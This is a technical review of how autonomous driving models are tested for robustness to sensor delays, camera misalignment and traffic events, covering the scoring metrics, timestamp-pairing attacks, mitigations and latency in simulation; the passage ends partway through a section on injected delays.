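# Robustness of autonomous driving models to changes in time, space and events

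## How driving models work and how their robustness is tested

An autonomous driving model is a neural network that takes a car's sensor data and computes the positions of other road users, their likely movements, a path to follow, or steering and braking commands. Engineers train such models on recorded or simulated driving. A model is robust to a kind of change if its output stays correct when the input changes in that way. Such changes are common in ordinary driving. For example, a sensor frame may arrive a tenth of a second late, a pothole may knock a camera out of alignment, or another driver may cut in.

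Many robustness tests change how the image looks. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Changes in time, space and road events (things that happen in traffic, such as a cut-in) are a separate problem. The model's output can be wrong even when every image is sharp and well lit, because the image shows an earlier moment, the camera has moved, or someone new has entered the scene.

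### From sensors to steering in a modular system

A modular system has separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. Such a system might drive a car through a city at 50 km/h using the sensors of *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The car would have six cameras that each take 12 images a second, five radars, and a LiDAR, a sensor that rotates 20 times a second and measures distance with laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points.

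One turn of the laser takes 50 milliseconds, in which the car travels 0.7 m, so the first and last points of a scan are measured from different places. Software has to shift the points to correct for the car's motion. To coordinate the cameras with the laser, the nuScenes car triggers each exposure as the laser sweeps past the centre of that camera's view. An image's timestamp is the time of its exposure, while a scan's is the time the turn ends, so an image and a scan that match well can have timestamps up to 50 milliseconds apart.

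Perception then turns the data into a list of objects. Sensor fusion combines cameras and LiDAR into one estimate of the scene, a detector places 3D boxes around road users, and a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. Earlier frames make velocity estimates much more accurate. When Caesar and colleagues gave a LiDAR detector ten scans (half a second) instead of one, its average velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s. They converted the older points to the current frame's coordinates and added each point's age in seconds, so an error in the age would cause an error in the velocity estimate.

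Driving models account for space through camera extrinsics, the position and orientation of each camera relative to the vehicle. The system needs them to convert a pixel into a direction on the road. If the stored orientation is off by one degree, the system places an object 50 m ahead almost 0.9 m to the side of its true position.

A prediction component extrapolates each road user's movement over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Each step adds to the latency, which is the time from capturing sensor data to applying the command computed from them. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m during a latency of 100 milliseconds.

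### The same moment in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end driving model uses one trained network, or a chain of jointly trained modules, to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) stresses that current models keep objects, maps and predictions as internal stages, trained to serve the final plan, so the view of these models as black boxes is mostly out of date. In UniAD, a widely used model from 2023, the perception and prediction modules pass learned vectors to one another and finally to a planner, which outputs the car's future waypoints (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024).

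Many of these models first build a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the surroundings with the car at its centre. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, give a version in which one can point to the exact places where space and time come in. Each cell of the map stands for a patch of ground. For each cell, the network sets up a vertical pillar of 3D points at fixed heights and projects every point into the camera images:

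z · (u, v, 1) = T · (x, y, h, 1)

Here x and y are the cell's position in metres, h is the height, u and v are the resulting pixel coordinates, z is a scale factor and T is the camera's projection matrix, which contains the extrinsics. The network collects image features around each projected point and combines them into the content of the cell. It takes T as given, so if the camera moves and T is not updated, the cell gets features from the wrong part of the image. The network also learns small offsets around each point, which may compensate for a slight error.

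To use information from earlier moments, the model keeps the BEV map from the previous step. It shifts that map to account for the car's own motion, so that each cell covers the same patch of ground in both maps, and a learned layer then merges the two. The shift aligns parked cars but not moving ones, so the layer has to learn how to match the moving cars. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that this kind of history helps planning as well as perception, so a timing error can harm both.

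Joint training can make robustness harder to study. Guan and colleagues point out that when a jointly trained model fails, it can be more difficult to find the part responsible. In a modular system, one can inspect the box list and see, for example, that the detector missed a cyclist.

### Perturbations and two requirements

A perturbation is a controlled change to a model's input, made to see how the output changes. Let f be the model and x its complete input (images, scans, timestamps, extrinsics and the car's own speed). A perturbation P with strength s turns x into P(x, s), and the tester compares f(P(x, s)) with f(x) or with the correct answer. To simulate a delay, P replaces the current camera frame with the one from s milliseconds earlier. To simulate a moved camera, P either re-renders the image from a new position or alters only the extrinsics. To simulate a road event, P adds or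 removes a road user.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) presents 27 perturbations for testing detectors, including temporal and spatial misalignment. Temporal misalignment means treating data captured at different moments as if they showed the same moment. The test simulates this by holding one sensor at its previous frame while the other advances. For spatial misalignment, the test adds random noise to the calibration matrices.

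What should the output do? That depends on whether the change bears on the correct action.

- **Invariance:** if the correct action is the same before and after the change, the output should stay the same, within a small tolerance.
- **Response:** if the correct action differs, the output should change to the new correct action. Changing is not enough by itself, since a car that swerves around a pedestrian into oncoming traffic has also changed its output.

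| Kind of change | The output should stay the same | The output should change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One camera's frame arrives 0.1 s late, on an unchanged road | The gap to the car ahead shrinks by the same amount in half the time, so braking must start earlier |
| Space | A mechanic remounts the front camera half a metre to the left and updates the extrinsics | The car itself is half a metre left of the lane centre and must steer right |
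| Road events | A parked car vanishes from the far side of a divided road | A pedestrian steps into the lane |

The two spatial cases produce nearly the same front image, so a model that uses only this image, without the extrinsics, has almost no way to get both right.

Models do fail both requirements. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, fed blank images to VAD, an end-to-end model that also receives the car's speed. Its perception collapsed but its planned path hardly changed, so it failed to respond. They then kept the camera images unaltered and set the speed input to 100 m/s, and the planned paths became absurd. Speed matters for planning, so not every reaction to it is a fault, but a false reading in an ordinary street scene does not change what the car should do.

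Testing invariance alone is misleading because a model that ignores its input gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues included such a baseline, which continues straight ahead at the current speed. On nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving, its planned path was on average 0.83 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.03 m for a version of UniAD without access to the car's speed.

Someone also has to decide which requirement applies to a given perturbation. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this by inspection. They excluded rotations, shears and reflections of the image because these can change the correct driving command or make it unclear even to a human. For a model that labels every pixel, they excluded all such geometric changes because the correct labels would have had to move with the image.

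### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data, so the model's output does not affect its next input. A closed-loop test runs the model in a simulator or a real vehicle, where its actions affect its later input. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for example, recomputes the sensor data as the car moves.

If a perturbation shifts the planned path 20 cm to the left, an open-loop test records a 20 cm error, and the next frame still comes from the human driver's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the car moves left, the next image comes from its new position, and the model either corrects the deviation or adds to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. Open-loop tests do use real sensor data and take few resources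 to repeat, whereas the simulated images and drivers in closed-loop tests differ from real ones. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that path errors on recordings do not reliably predict closed-loop scores.

### The scores

**Mean average precision (mAP)** measures how well a model detects objects, and higher is better. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as the detector's confidence threshold varies. On nuScenes, a predicted box counts as a match if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. mAP averages the results over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and over ten object classes.

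KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe with about 15,000 LiDAR scans and forward-facing stereo images, uses a stricter rule. For cars, the predicted and true boxes must overlap by at least 70% of their combined volume. This makes KITTI less tolerant of timing errors. If a 4.5 m car is moving at 50 km/h and the detector's data are 0.1 s old, the predicted box is 1.4 m behind the car. The box still matches at the 2 and 4 m thresholds on nuScenes, but on KITTI the overlap is about 53% and the detection counts as a miss.

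**The nuScenes detection score (NDS)** adds the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). Caesar and colleagues compared a LiDAR detector and a camera detector with almost identical mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. The LiDAR detector had an NDS of 45.3% and the camera detector 38.4%, largely because the camera detector was worse at estimating position and velocity. The camera detector's velocity error of 1.55 m/s was already above the cap of 1, so a perturbation could make its velocity estimates much worse without lowering the score.

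**L2 error** is the distance in metres between the planned path and the path recorded from a human driver, usually at 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that VAD's code averages the error over all time steps up to the chosen moment, while UniAD's code uses only the error at that moment. If the planned path is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m from the recorded path at successive half-second steps, the two-second error is 0.5 m by VAD's method and 0.8 m by UniAD's.

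In open-loop tests, **collision rate** is the percentage of cases in which a car-sized box placed at the planned waypoints overlaps a recorded road user. The recorded road users cannot brake or swerve in response, and the metric does not penalize leaving the road.

**Driving score** is the main closed-loop score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define it for each route as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor:

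penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient · number of infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops halfway without an infraction, so the infractions are needed to interpret a driving score. Scores from different versions of the leaderboard are not comparable, because CARLA changed the formula to prevent teams from gaining by stopping early, which was possible under an older exponential penalty.

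### Absolute and relative performance

After a perturbation one can report the score itself or the loss relative to the clean score, the score on unperturbed input. Dong and colleagues use both, and define the relative loss as

relative corruption error = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

If detector A's score falls from 60 to 45 and detector B's from 40 to 34, A has lost 25% and B only 15%, yet A still detects more after the perturbation than B did before it. The absolute score matters more when choosing a detector to put in a car, while the relative loss is better for studying what makes a design sensitive. Relative change is misleading for errors that start near zero. An L2 error that grows from 0.1 to 0.2 m has doubled, although the car is only 10 cm further off.

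Dong and colleagues average each detector's results over many perturbations at five strengths each, so a detector can have a good average and still fail badly on one perturbation.

### Random, natural and worst-case perturbations

A tester can test the same physical change in three ways. For example, if a camera may rotate by up to two degrees, the tester can draw angles at random from that range, use angles measured on cars in service, or search the range for the angle that most degrades the model's performance.

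Testing a model on random draws estimates how often it fails under the distribution the tester chose. If the model passes a thousand independent draws without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that distribution. If real cameras sag downwards and the test rotates them evenly in all directions, the figure is a poor guide to how often the model fails with real cameras.

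Natural perturbations are changes that arise in use, so their sizes and combinations are realistic. Test results on them are the best guide to how a model will perform on similar roads with similar cars. However, these perturbations make it hard to isolate causes, since a car with a loose camera may also have a dirty lens. Rare cases may also be missing from the data.

Worst-case, or adversarial, perturbations are found by optimisation. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form for images, which is to find the change δ that maximises the model's error while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. A successful search proves that a failure exists within the limit, but it doesn't show how often such a failure would occur. The paper adds that an error in one component need not affect the driving of the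 whole system. An unsuccessful search proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded.

That last problem is less severe for time and space than for pixels. An attack can alter each of the 1.44 million pixels in a nuScenes image, whereas a delay is a single number and a camera rotation is three. A tester can try every delay from 0 to 200 milliseconds in one-millisecond steps, but only a formal guarantee can cover the model's behaviour between those steps.

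## Sensor streams that arrive late or out of step

A fusion system needs a camera image and a LiDAR scan from the same moment, but the sensors do not produce matched pairs. Cameras in driving systems typically take 30 to 60 images a second, and LiDARs take 10 to 20 scans. The sensors run on separate schedules, and their messages take varying amounts of time to cross the car's network. Software pairs images with scans by comparing timestamps, without checking whether the contents match.

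### Pairing by timestamp

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual procedure. The software keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For a camera message with timestamp t_C, it finds the LiDAR message whose timestamp t_L is nearest and accepts the pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance set by the engineers. ROS 2, a software framework that many driving systems use to pass messages between components, includes a standard module for this. Shahriar and colleagues set its tolerance to 0.1 s in their experiments.

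A timestamp can be wrong. If u_C and u_L are the moments at which the sensors really captured their data, there are two kinds of misalignment:

reported misalignment = |t_C − t_L|

true misalignment = |u_C − u_L|

The software can compute only the reported misalignment between the camera and LiDAR data. If the camera's timestamps are off by φ_C and the LiDAR's by φ_L, the true misalignment can be as large as the reported misalignment plus φ_C plus φ_L. A small reported misalignment therefore doesn't guarantee a small true one unless the clocks are right.

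Suppose the LiDAR's clock is 0.1 s fast. The LiDAR captures a scan at 12.30 s and labels it 12.40 s. The camera, whose clock is correct, takes an image at 12.41 s. The software accepts the pair because the reported misalignment is 0.01 s, although the true misalignment is 0.11 s. It should have paired the image with the next scan, captured at 12.40 s, but skips that scan because it is labeled 12.50 s. Shahriar and colleagues produced errors of this kind on a test bench of small computers that replayed KITTI recordings over an automotive network. When they disturbed the clocks, the true misalignment rose far above the tolerance while the software kept accepting pairs.

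Data can also be old without being misaligned, so the age of a message, which is the time between its capture and fusion, matters separately from misalignment. If the image and the scan are both half a second old, they match each other but not the current state of the road.

Small timing offsets occur even when nothing is faulty. When a camera takes 10 images a second on its own schedule, the nearest image can be up to 50 milliseconds away from a scan, and at 30 images a second up to 17 milliseconds. In *CATS-V2V*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared datasets in which vehicles share sensor data with each other or with roadside units. The earlier real-world datasets typically have offsets of more than 20 milliseconds, in which time an object with a relative speed of 72 km/h moves 40 cm. They reduced the offset in their own dataset to 1 millisecond by triggering all sensors from GPS time,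 but still had to correct the points within each scan for the car's own motion, by up to 2 m at 72 km/h. Simulators usually generate all sensor data for the same instant, so tests in them leave out these errors unless someone adds them.

Larger offsets come from faults such as an unstable computer, a loose connection or too little cable bandwidth. In rare cases, one sensor's data can stay stuck for more than a minute, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022).

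### What a tenth of a second does to a box

When a car drives at 10 m/s towards a parked car, a scan that is 0.1 s old shows the parked car 1 m further ahead than it is. This error is unsafe because the planner has less room to stop than the scan shows.

KITTI matches boxes by their overlap. If two identical boxes of length L lie in line and one is displaced lengthwise by d, they share a length of L − d and together cover L + d:

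overlap = (L − d) / (L + d)

For a 4 m car displaced by 1 m, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, which is below KITTI's threshold of 0.7. A box that was exactly right a tenth of a second ago therefore matches no real car, so the box counts as a false detection and the car as a miss.

The overlap falls below 0.7 once d exceeds 0.176 · L, which is about 0.7 m for this car. With a delay of 0.1 s, the car shifts by more than that if its relative speed along its length is above 7 m/s (25 km/h). A car ahead that drives at the same speed as one's own does not move in vehicle coordinates, so its old box still matches. If both cars drive at 10 m/s, an oncoming car is 2 m from its old box, and the overlap is 0.33. mAP on KITTI can therefore drop sharply even if the detector correctly located every car in the scan it received.

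### One late frame

In Shahriar and colleagues' DejaVu attack, someone with access to the car's network changes the timing of sensor messages but not their contents. To measure the effect on perception, the researchers delayed the test data for trained detectors by up to five frames, first for one sensor and then for both. MVXNet, tested on KITTI, attaches image features to the LiDAR data at an early stage. BEVFusion, tested on nuScenes, turns each sensor's data into a bird's-eye-view map and merges the two maps.

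| Detector and dataset | Class | mAP, no delay | mAP, LiDAR one frame late | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Car | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| | Pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| | Cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Car | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
| | Pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| | Motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

Late images did far less harm. They barely changed MVXNet's scores, and a camera delay of one frame lowered BEVFusion's car mAP by 7.4%. When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's car mAP fell to 9.6.

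The meaning of these numbers depends on how long a frame is. On KITTI a frame is 0.1 s, because the LiDAR makes 10 scans a second. On nuScenes it could be 0.05 s, the interval between scans, or 0.5 s, the interval between labelled moments. Shahriar and colleagues give both rates but do not say which one defines their frame.

Their results suggest that a frame lasts 0.5 s. When both sensors are one frame late, the image and the scan agree, and a detector that reads them correctly places each car where it was one frame ago. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a frame of 0.05 s would put the box off by 0.5 m. nuScenes would still accept that box at the 1, 2 and 4 m thresholds, so mAP could hardly drop to 9.6. A frame of 0.5 s would put the box off by 5 m, which exceeds all four thresholds. Delaying the LiDAR by further frames barely lowered BEVFusion's score, which also fits a 0.5 s frame, since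 the first frame of delay would already have made the detector lose most cars in relative motion. If this is right, BEVFusion faced a delay five times as long as MVXNet did, and the relative losses in the table cannot be used to compare the two designs.

When both sensors are late, the model probably causes little of the collapse. The sensors do not contradict each other, and the score is low because the test compares an old scene with current labels. The case where only the LiDAR is late is a better test of the model, because the current image still shows where the car is now. MVXNet made almost no use of that image. BEVFusion seems to have made some, since it scored 30.5 with current images and 9.6 with old ones.

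On KITTI, the overlap rule alone could account for most of the loss among cars with a relative speed above 25 km/h. It does not obviously explain why pedestrians did better than cars, because a displacement of 1 m leaves no overlap for a box the size of a person and so should have hurt pedestrians more. Perhaps the recording car drove more slowly where there were pedestrians, but the study does not break the results down by speed. Scoring the boxes again against the labels from the moment of the scan could settle the question. If the score recovered, the detector had worked correctly on old data.

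### Stuck sensors

The 2022 benchmark had already found the same imbalance between the sensors. It replaced a share of one sensor's frames, from 10% to 90%, with the frame before, and left the labels as they were. The loss grew in proportion to the share of stuck frames, so the main results use 50%. For nuScenes they are:

| Detector | Sensors | mAP, clean | Half of LiDAR frames stuck | Half of camera frames stuck |
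|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |

The two single-sensor detectors lost about half their score, roughly as expected if the stuck frames contributed nothing. Fusion did not help much when the LiDAR was stuck. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* proposes that a fusion model with one faulty sensor should do no worse than a model that uses only the healthy one. TransFusion narrowly failed this test. With half its LiDAR frames stuck and all its images current, it scored 33.4, while the camera-only DETR3D scored 34.9.

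Stuck cameras hardly affected TransFusion, but adding cameras had improved its nuScenes detection score by only 1.5 points. Like the baseline that drives straight ahead, it is probably robust because it makes little use of the input.

MVX-Net lost a fifth of its mAP when half the camera frames were stuck, but Shahriar and colleagues found that late images barely affected the same design on KITTI. On Waymo, another dataset of recorded driving, the 2022 benchmark measured only a small drop, from 59.7 to 58.2. A model's sensitivity to one sensor therefore seems to depend a good deal on the data used to train and test it.

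### Why a shared delay hardly hurts tracking

A tracker has to recognise the same car from frame to frame, and here the cameras mattered more. Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, which detects and tracks objects in one network, on cars in KITTI. Their main measure was multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker assigns a new identity to a car it is already tracking. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered MOTA by 73%. The researchers suggest that images help a tracker more than sparse LiDAR points do because colour and texture distinguish one car from another. They did not test this explanation.

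MOTA fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were five frames late, because the tracker received the same recording, just half a second later. Every image still matched its scan and each car moved between frames exactly as before, so the tracker could still link cars from one frame to the next. MOTA fell by 60.5% when each sensor's delay varied at random up to five frames. Random delays disrupt the sequence, so a car may seem to jump ahead, stand still and then move backwards.

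The 1.4% figure does not show that a car can safely act on tracks half a second old. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a car moves 5 m in that time, more than its own length. If the test had compared the old tracks with current labels, MOTA should have collapsed, as the detection scores did. The scoring probably allowed for the shared delay, although the paper does not say which frame's labels it used. The result is evidence of how well the tracker links objects. Old positions are still dangerous, just as they are when computation is slow, which also leaves the data consistent but out of date.

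### Planned paths and simulated driving

In *FLOWAD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how an end-to-end planner that uses cameras performs when some input frames are old. The planner, FlowAD, divides the images into vertical strips and learns to predict how the contents of each strip change as the car moves. The researchers drew each input frame at random from the current frame and the two before it. On nuScenes, detection mAP fell from 52.3 to 50.5 and the average L2 error rose from 0.52 to 0.53 m, while the collision rate stayed at 0.05%.

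These losses are surprisingly small. If all three frames were equally likely, two thirds of the inputs were old, yet FlowAD lost about 3% of its mAP. DETR3D lost half of its mAP when half its frames were stuck. Learning to predict how a scene changes may well help with old frames, but the difference is so large that the two tests were probably not equally hard. Guo and colleagues do not give the interval between frames in seconds or say whether the old images were paired with the car's recorded position from the same moment.

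The small change in L2 error is weak evidence too, since even blank images hardly changed the path that VAD planned. Guo and colleagues also measured reaction time, defined as the number of frames from a navigation command until the planned position three seconds ahead is within 0.5 m of the human driver's. When they combined old frames with image noise and calibration error, L2 error rose only from 0.52 to 0.57 m, but reaction time more than doubled, from 0.91 to 2.17 frames. L2 error can hide a slower response because it is averaged over mostly uneventful driving.

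Both of those measures come from recordings. Shahriar and colleagues tested how late data affect a moving car by running Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo and feeding it old LiDAR scans with current timestamps. In one scenario the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the car's estimate of its own position, and the car drifted into a kerb.

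The simulation shows that late data can cause collisions, but the paper does not report the number of runs, so how often this happens is unknown. The failures came from old LiDAR scans that the system treated as new, not from a conflict between camera and LiDAR. Autoware detected other road users mainly by LiDAR, and the simulated car's only camera was used for traffic lights.

Shahriar and colleagues list further limits. They did not test a physical vehicle, and an attacker would need access to the car's network and detailed knowledge of its sensors. Their detection and tracking tests left out the natural variation in network delays and used recordings with low frame rates. At a higher frame rate, a one-frame delay would be shorter and displace objects less.

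### Correcting for old data

If the system knows how old a scan is, part of the remedy is simple. Over a short delay, an object's displacement in vehicle coordinates is roughly

displacement = (velocity of the object − velocity of the car) · delay

The system can use the car's known velocity to shift the old points, as Caesar and colleagues did when they combined ten scans. This corrects the positions of parked cars but not those of moving cars, whose movement the system has to estimate.

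Methods for badly calibrated sensors do not solve the problem of delay, because a calibration error moves all the points of a scan by one common transformation, whereas a delay moves each object by a different amount. In *TIMEALIGN*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested GraphBEV, a fusion detector designed to tolerate calibration errors, with the LiDAR one frame late. GraphBEV's average precision for cars on nuScenes fell from 82.3 to 59.5.

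They then extended GraphBEV into TimeAlign, which predicts what the current scan should contain. TimeAlign converts the three previous scans into bird's-eye-view features. Starting from the oldest, a recurrent network predicts the features of the next scan, then uses its own prediction to predict the one after that, until it reaches the present. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual features.

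TimeAlign now has two versions of the LiDAR features, one predicted and one from the latest scan to arrive, which may be old. It compares each with the current image features and learns offsets that align the LiDAR features with them. It then merges the two corrected versions. The model has to learn when not to rely on the latest scan, so Song and colleagues randomly replaced current scans with earlier ones during training.

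| Average precision on nuScenes | GraphBEV, current LiDAR | GraphBEV, one frame late | TimeAlign, current LiDAR | TimeAlign, one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.3 | 59.5 | 78.9 | 65.6 |
| Truck | 59.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 | 51.3 |
| Bus | 98.0 | 30.6 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Pedestrian | 85.8 | 61.3 | 84.0 | 75.9 |

TimeAlign did better than GraphBEV in all four classes when the LiDAR data was late, but lost 3.4 points for cars when it was on time. Song and colleagues attribute that loss to prediction errors, which the model does not fully filter out even when it has a current scan. They tested only on the small "mini" part of nuScenes, so the large gain for buses may depend on a few vehicles. They also did not train GraphBEV on late scans, so some of the improvement may come from the training data rather than the prediction.

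Adding faulty data to training has had mixed results on its own. The 2022 benchmark fine-tuned MVX-Net on a mixture of clean data and all its simulated faults, including stuck frames. On nuScenes, average mAP rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under LiDAR faults, where the model was weakest. mAP on clean data also fell, from 61.0 to 59.4.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report a larger gain. Their LiDAR network estimates how uncertain it is about each proposed box, and they trained the fusion network on boxes drawn at random from within that uncertainty. On KITTI this raised average precision under misalignment by up to nearly 20 points. They call the fault temporal misalignment, but they simulated it by moving the whole point cloud sideways or lengthwise by a random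 distance, so all objects moved together, as they would after a calibration error. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the method handles delayed scans, in which parked and moving cars shift by different amounts.

### Checking whether the sensors agree

Corrections based on a scan's age fail if its timestamp is false. Cryptographically signed timestamps and message counters make tampering harder, and comparing several clocks can reveal that one is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues also tried to detect misalignment from the data themselves. They trained a network to map images and scans into a common space where their similarity can be computed. Comparing each of the last three images with each of the last three scans gives a 3 × 3 table of similarities. A second model, trained only on normal driving, flags tables that look unusual.

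The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the detector gives a random misaligned sample a higher misalignment score than a random normal one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For constant delays, the result was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For random delays, it fell to 0.92 and 0.88, because some random shifts leave the images and scans nearly in step.

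That may not be enough for use on the road. At ten pairs a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The normal training data also came from the same test recordings as the evaluation data, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that such a detector may not generalize to unfamiliar driving or to an attacker who adapts to it.

A comparison between camera and LiDAR also cannot reveal a delay that is the same in both, because their data still agree. BEVFusion's car mAP was lowest in this case. To detect such a delay, the system needs a third source of information, such as wheel speed or an inertial sensor. When the car brakes, for example, the wheels slow down at once, but in half-second-old images the road still approaches at the earlier speed. A system that detects this conflict can slow down and leave a larger gap until the data are current again.

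## Delay between sensing and acting

Even when camera images and LiDAR scans match, they are out of date by the time a model has processed them. While the model computes, the car keeps following an earlier command or plan, and this movement changes which command would be right, an effect that only a closed-loop test can show.

### Where the time goes

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed each stage on an electric van that followed the plans of DriveVA, a five-billion-parameter network that plans a path from front-camera video. Reprojecting the newest image, compressing it and passing it on took 0.12 s. Inference, the network's own computation, took 1.03 s. Decoding, further preprocessing and publishing the plan took another 0.34 s. The median time from the newest image to the finished plan was 1.50 s, almost 50% longer than inference alone.

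The image keeps aging while the car follows the plan. If each plan takes L seconds to produce and a new one arrives every T seconds, the age of the image the car is acting on rises from L to L + T, then drops back to L. For DriveVA, L and T were both about 1.5 s, so the age should average 2.25 s. Huang and colleagues measured a median of 2.26 s.

A faster network does not always shorten the delay much. LTF, a small model that uses three cameras, needed only 0.06 s for inference on the same van. But about 0.70 s passed between the exposure of its oldest image and the start of inference, mostly because the system had to wait for the image from a side camera.

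Inference time also depends on what else the computer is running. ReCogDrive, another of the models, took 0.51 s in the laboratory and 0.63 s on the van's computer, which has the same type of graphics processor. With all the van's usual software running, it took 1.33 s. Closing three display programs and the added camera's network software reduced this to 0.74 s.

None of these figures includes actuation. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this last stage to a simulated car. In the model, even a command that arrives on time takes effect gradually, because steering, throttle and brake can change only at a limited rate and the engine's acceleration then approaches its new value exponentially.

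### Why a simulator that waits hides latency

CARLA benchmarks normally run in synchronous mode. The simulator produces a frame, waits for the model's command and then advances by a fixed step, usually 0.05 s. No simulated time passes while the model computes, so a model that takes two seconds gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that takes 20 milliseconds. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that this also applies to Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 m long, with situations such as cut-ins and emergency braking.

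In 2020, Li, Wang and Ramanan introduced streaming evaluation for perception models, which scores an output against the world at the time the output is ready. At each moment t, the test takes the newest output that the model has finished and compares it with the true scene at t:

input time used at t = the latest s for which s + L(s) ≤ t

Here s is the time when a sensor captured the input and L(s) is the time the model took to process it. Suppose a detector takes 0.1 s per image and starts on the next image as soon as it finishes. Its newest output is between 0.1 and 0.2 s old, so a car approaching at a relative speed of 20 m/s is 2 to 4 m closer than its box. A faster but less accurate detector can score higher.

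Ji and colleagues added a similar penalty to closed-loop tests. They measure the inference time t_i at every decision, skip n updates and keep the previous command for n + 1 simulation steps of length Δt:

n = max(0, int(t_i / Δt) − 1)

With steps of 0.05 s, an inference time of 0.13 s gives n = 1, and the car keeps its previous command for 0.10 s. The formula rounds down, so it somewhat understates the delay. Any inference time below 0.1 s gives n = 0, so a model that needs 0.09 s is assigned the same delay as one that needs 0.01 s.

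### How delay can cause sudden failure

A driver who corrects a deviation from the lane centre using an old view keeps steering back after the car has already reached the centre. The car overshoots, and the next correction is late too. The simplest equation for this is

dy/dt = −K · y(t − τ)

where y is the deviation, τ is the delay and K is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, y shrinks exponentially for any positive K.

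To find the limit, assume that the deviation oscillates with constant amplitude, y = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω · sin(ωt) and the right side is −K · cos(ωt − ωτ). The two agree at all times only if ωτ = π/2 and ω = K. The error therefore dies out only while

K · τ < π/2

With K = 5 per second, the limit is about 0.31 s. At a delay of 0.30 s, the car swings from side to side but slowly settles. At 0.33 s, each swing is larger than the one before. The extra 30 milliseconds make the car leave its lane, although the same increase at a much shorter delay would hardly matter.

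The limit also depends on speed. For a given steering angle, a faster car moves sideways sooner, which effectively raises K and lowers the delay the car can tolerate. A gentler controller tolerates more delay but takes longer to correct each error.

The equation illustrates a threshold but does not by itself explain any one experiment. It leaves out the car's inertia, its steering lag and everything a planner does besides correcting a deviation. A car can also fail abruptly for a simpler reason, such as braking too late for an obstacle.

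### Injected delays in simulation

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) reports an abrupt failure of this kind. Its network computes steering, throttle and brake from one camera image and the car's speed. Weng and Yun tested it in CARLA on four routes in two towns, each with three levels of traffic, for 12 runs per configuration. After the network computed a new command, the simulator kept applying the previous one for the length of the injected delay.

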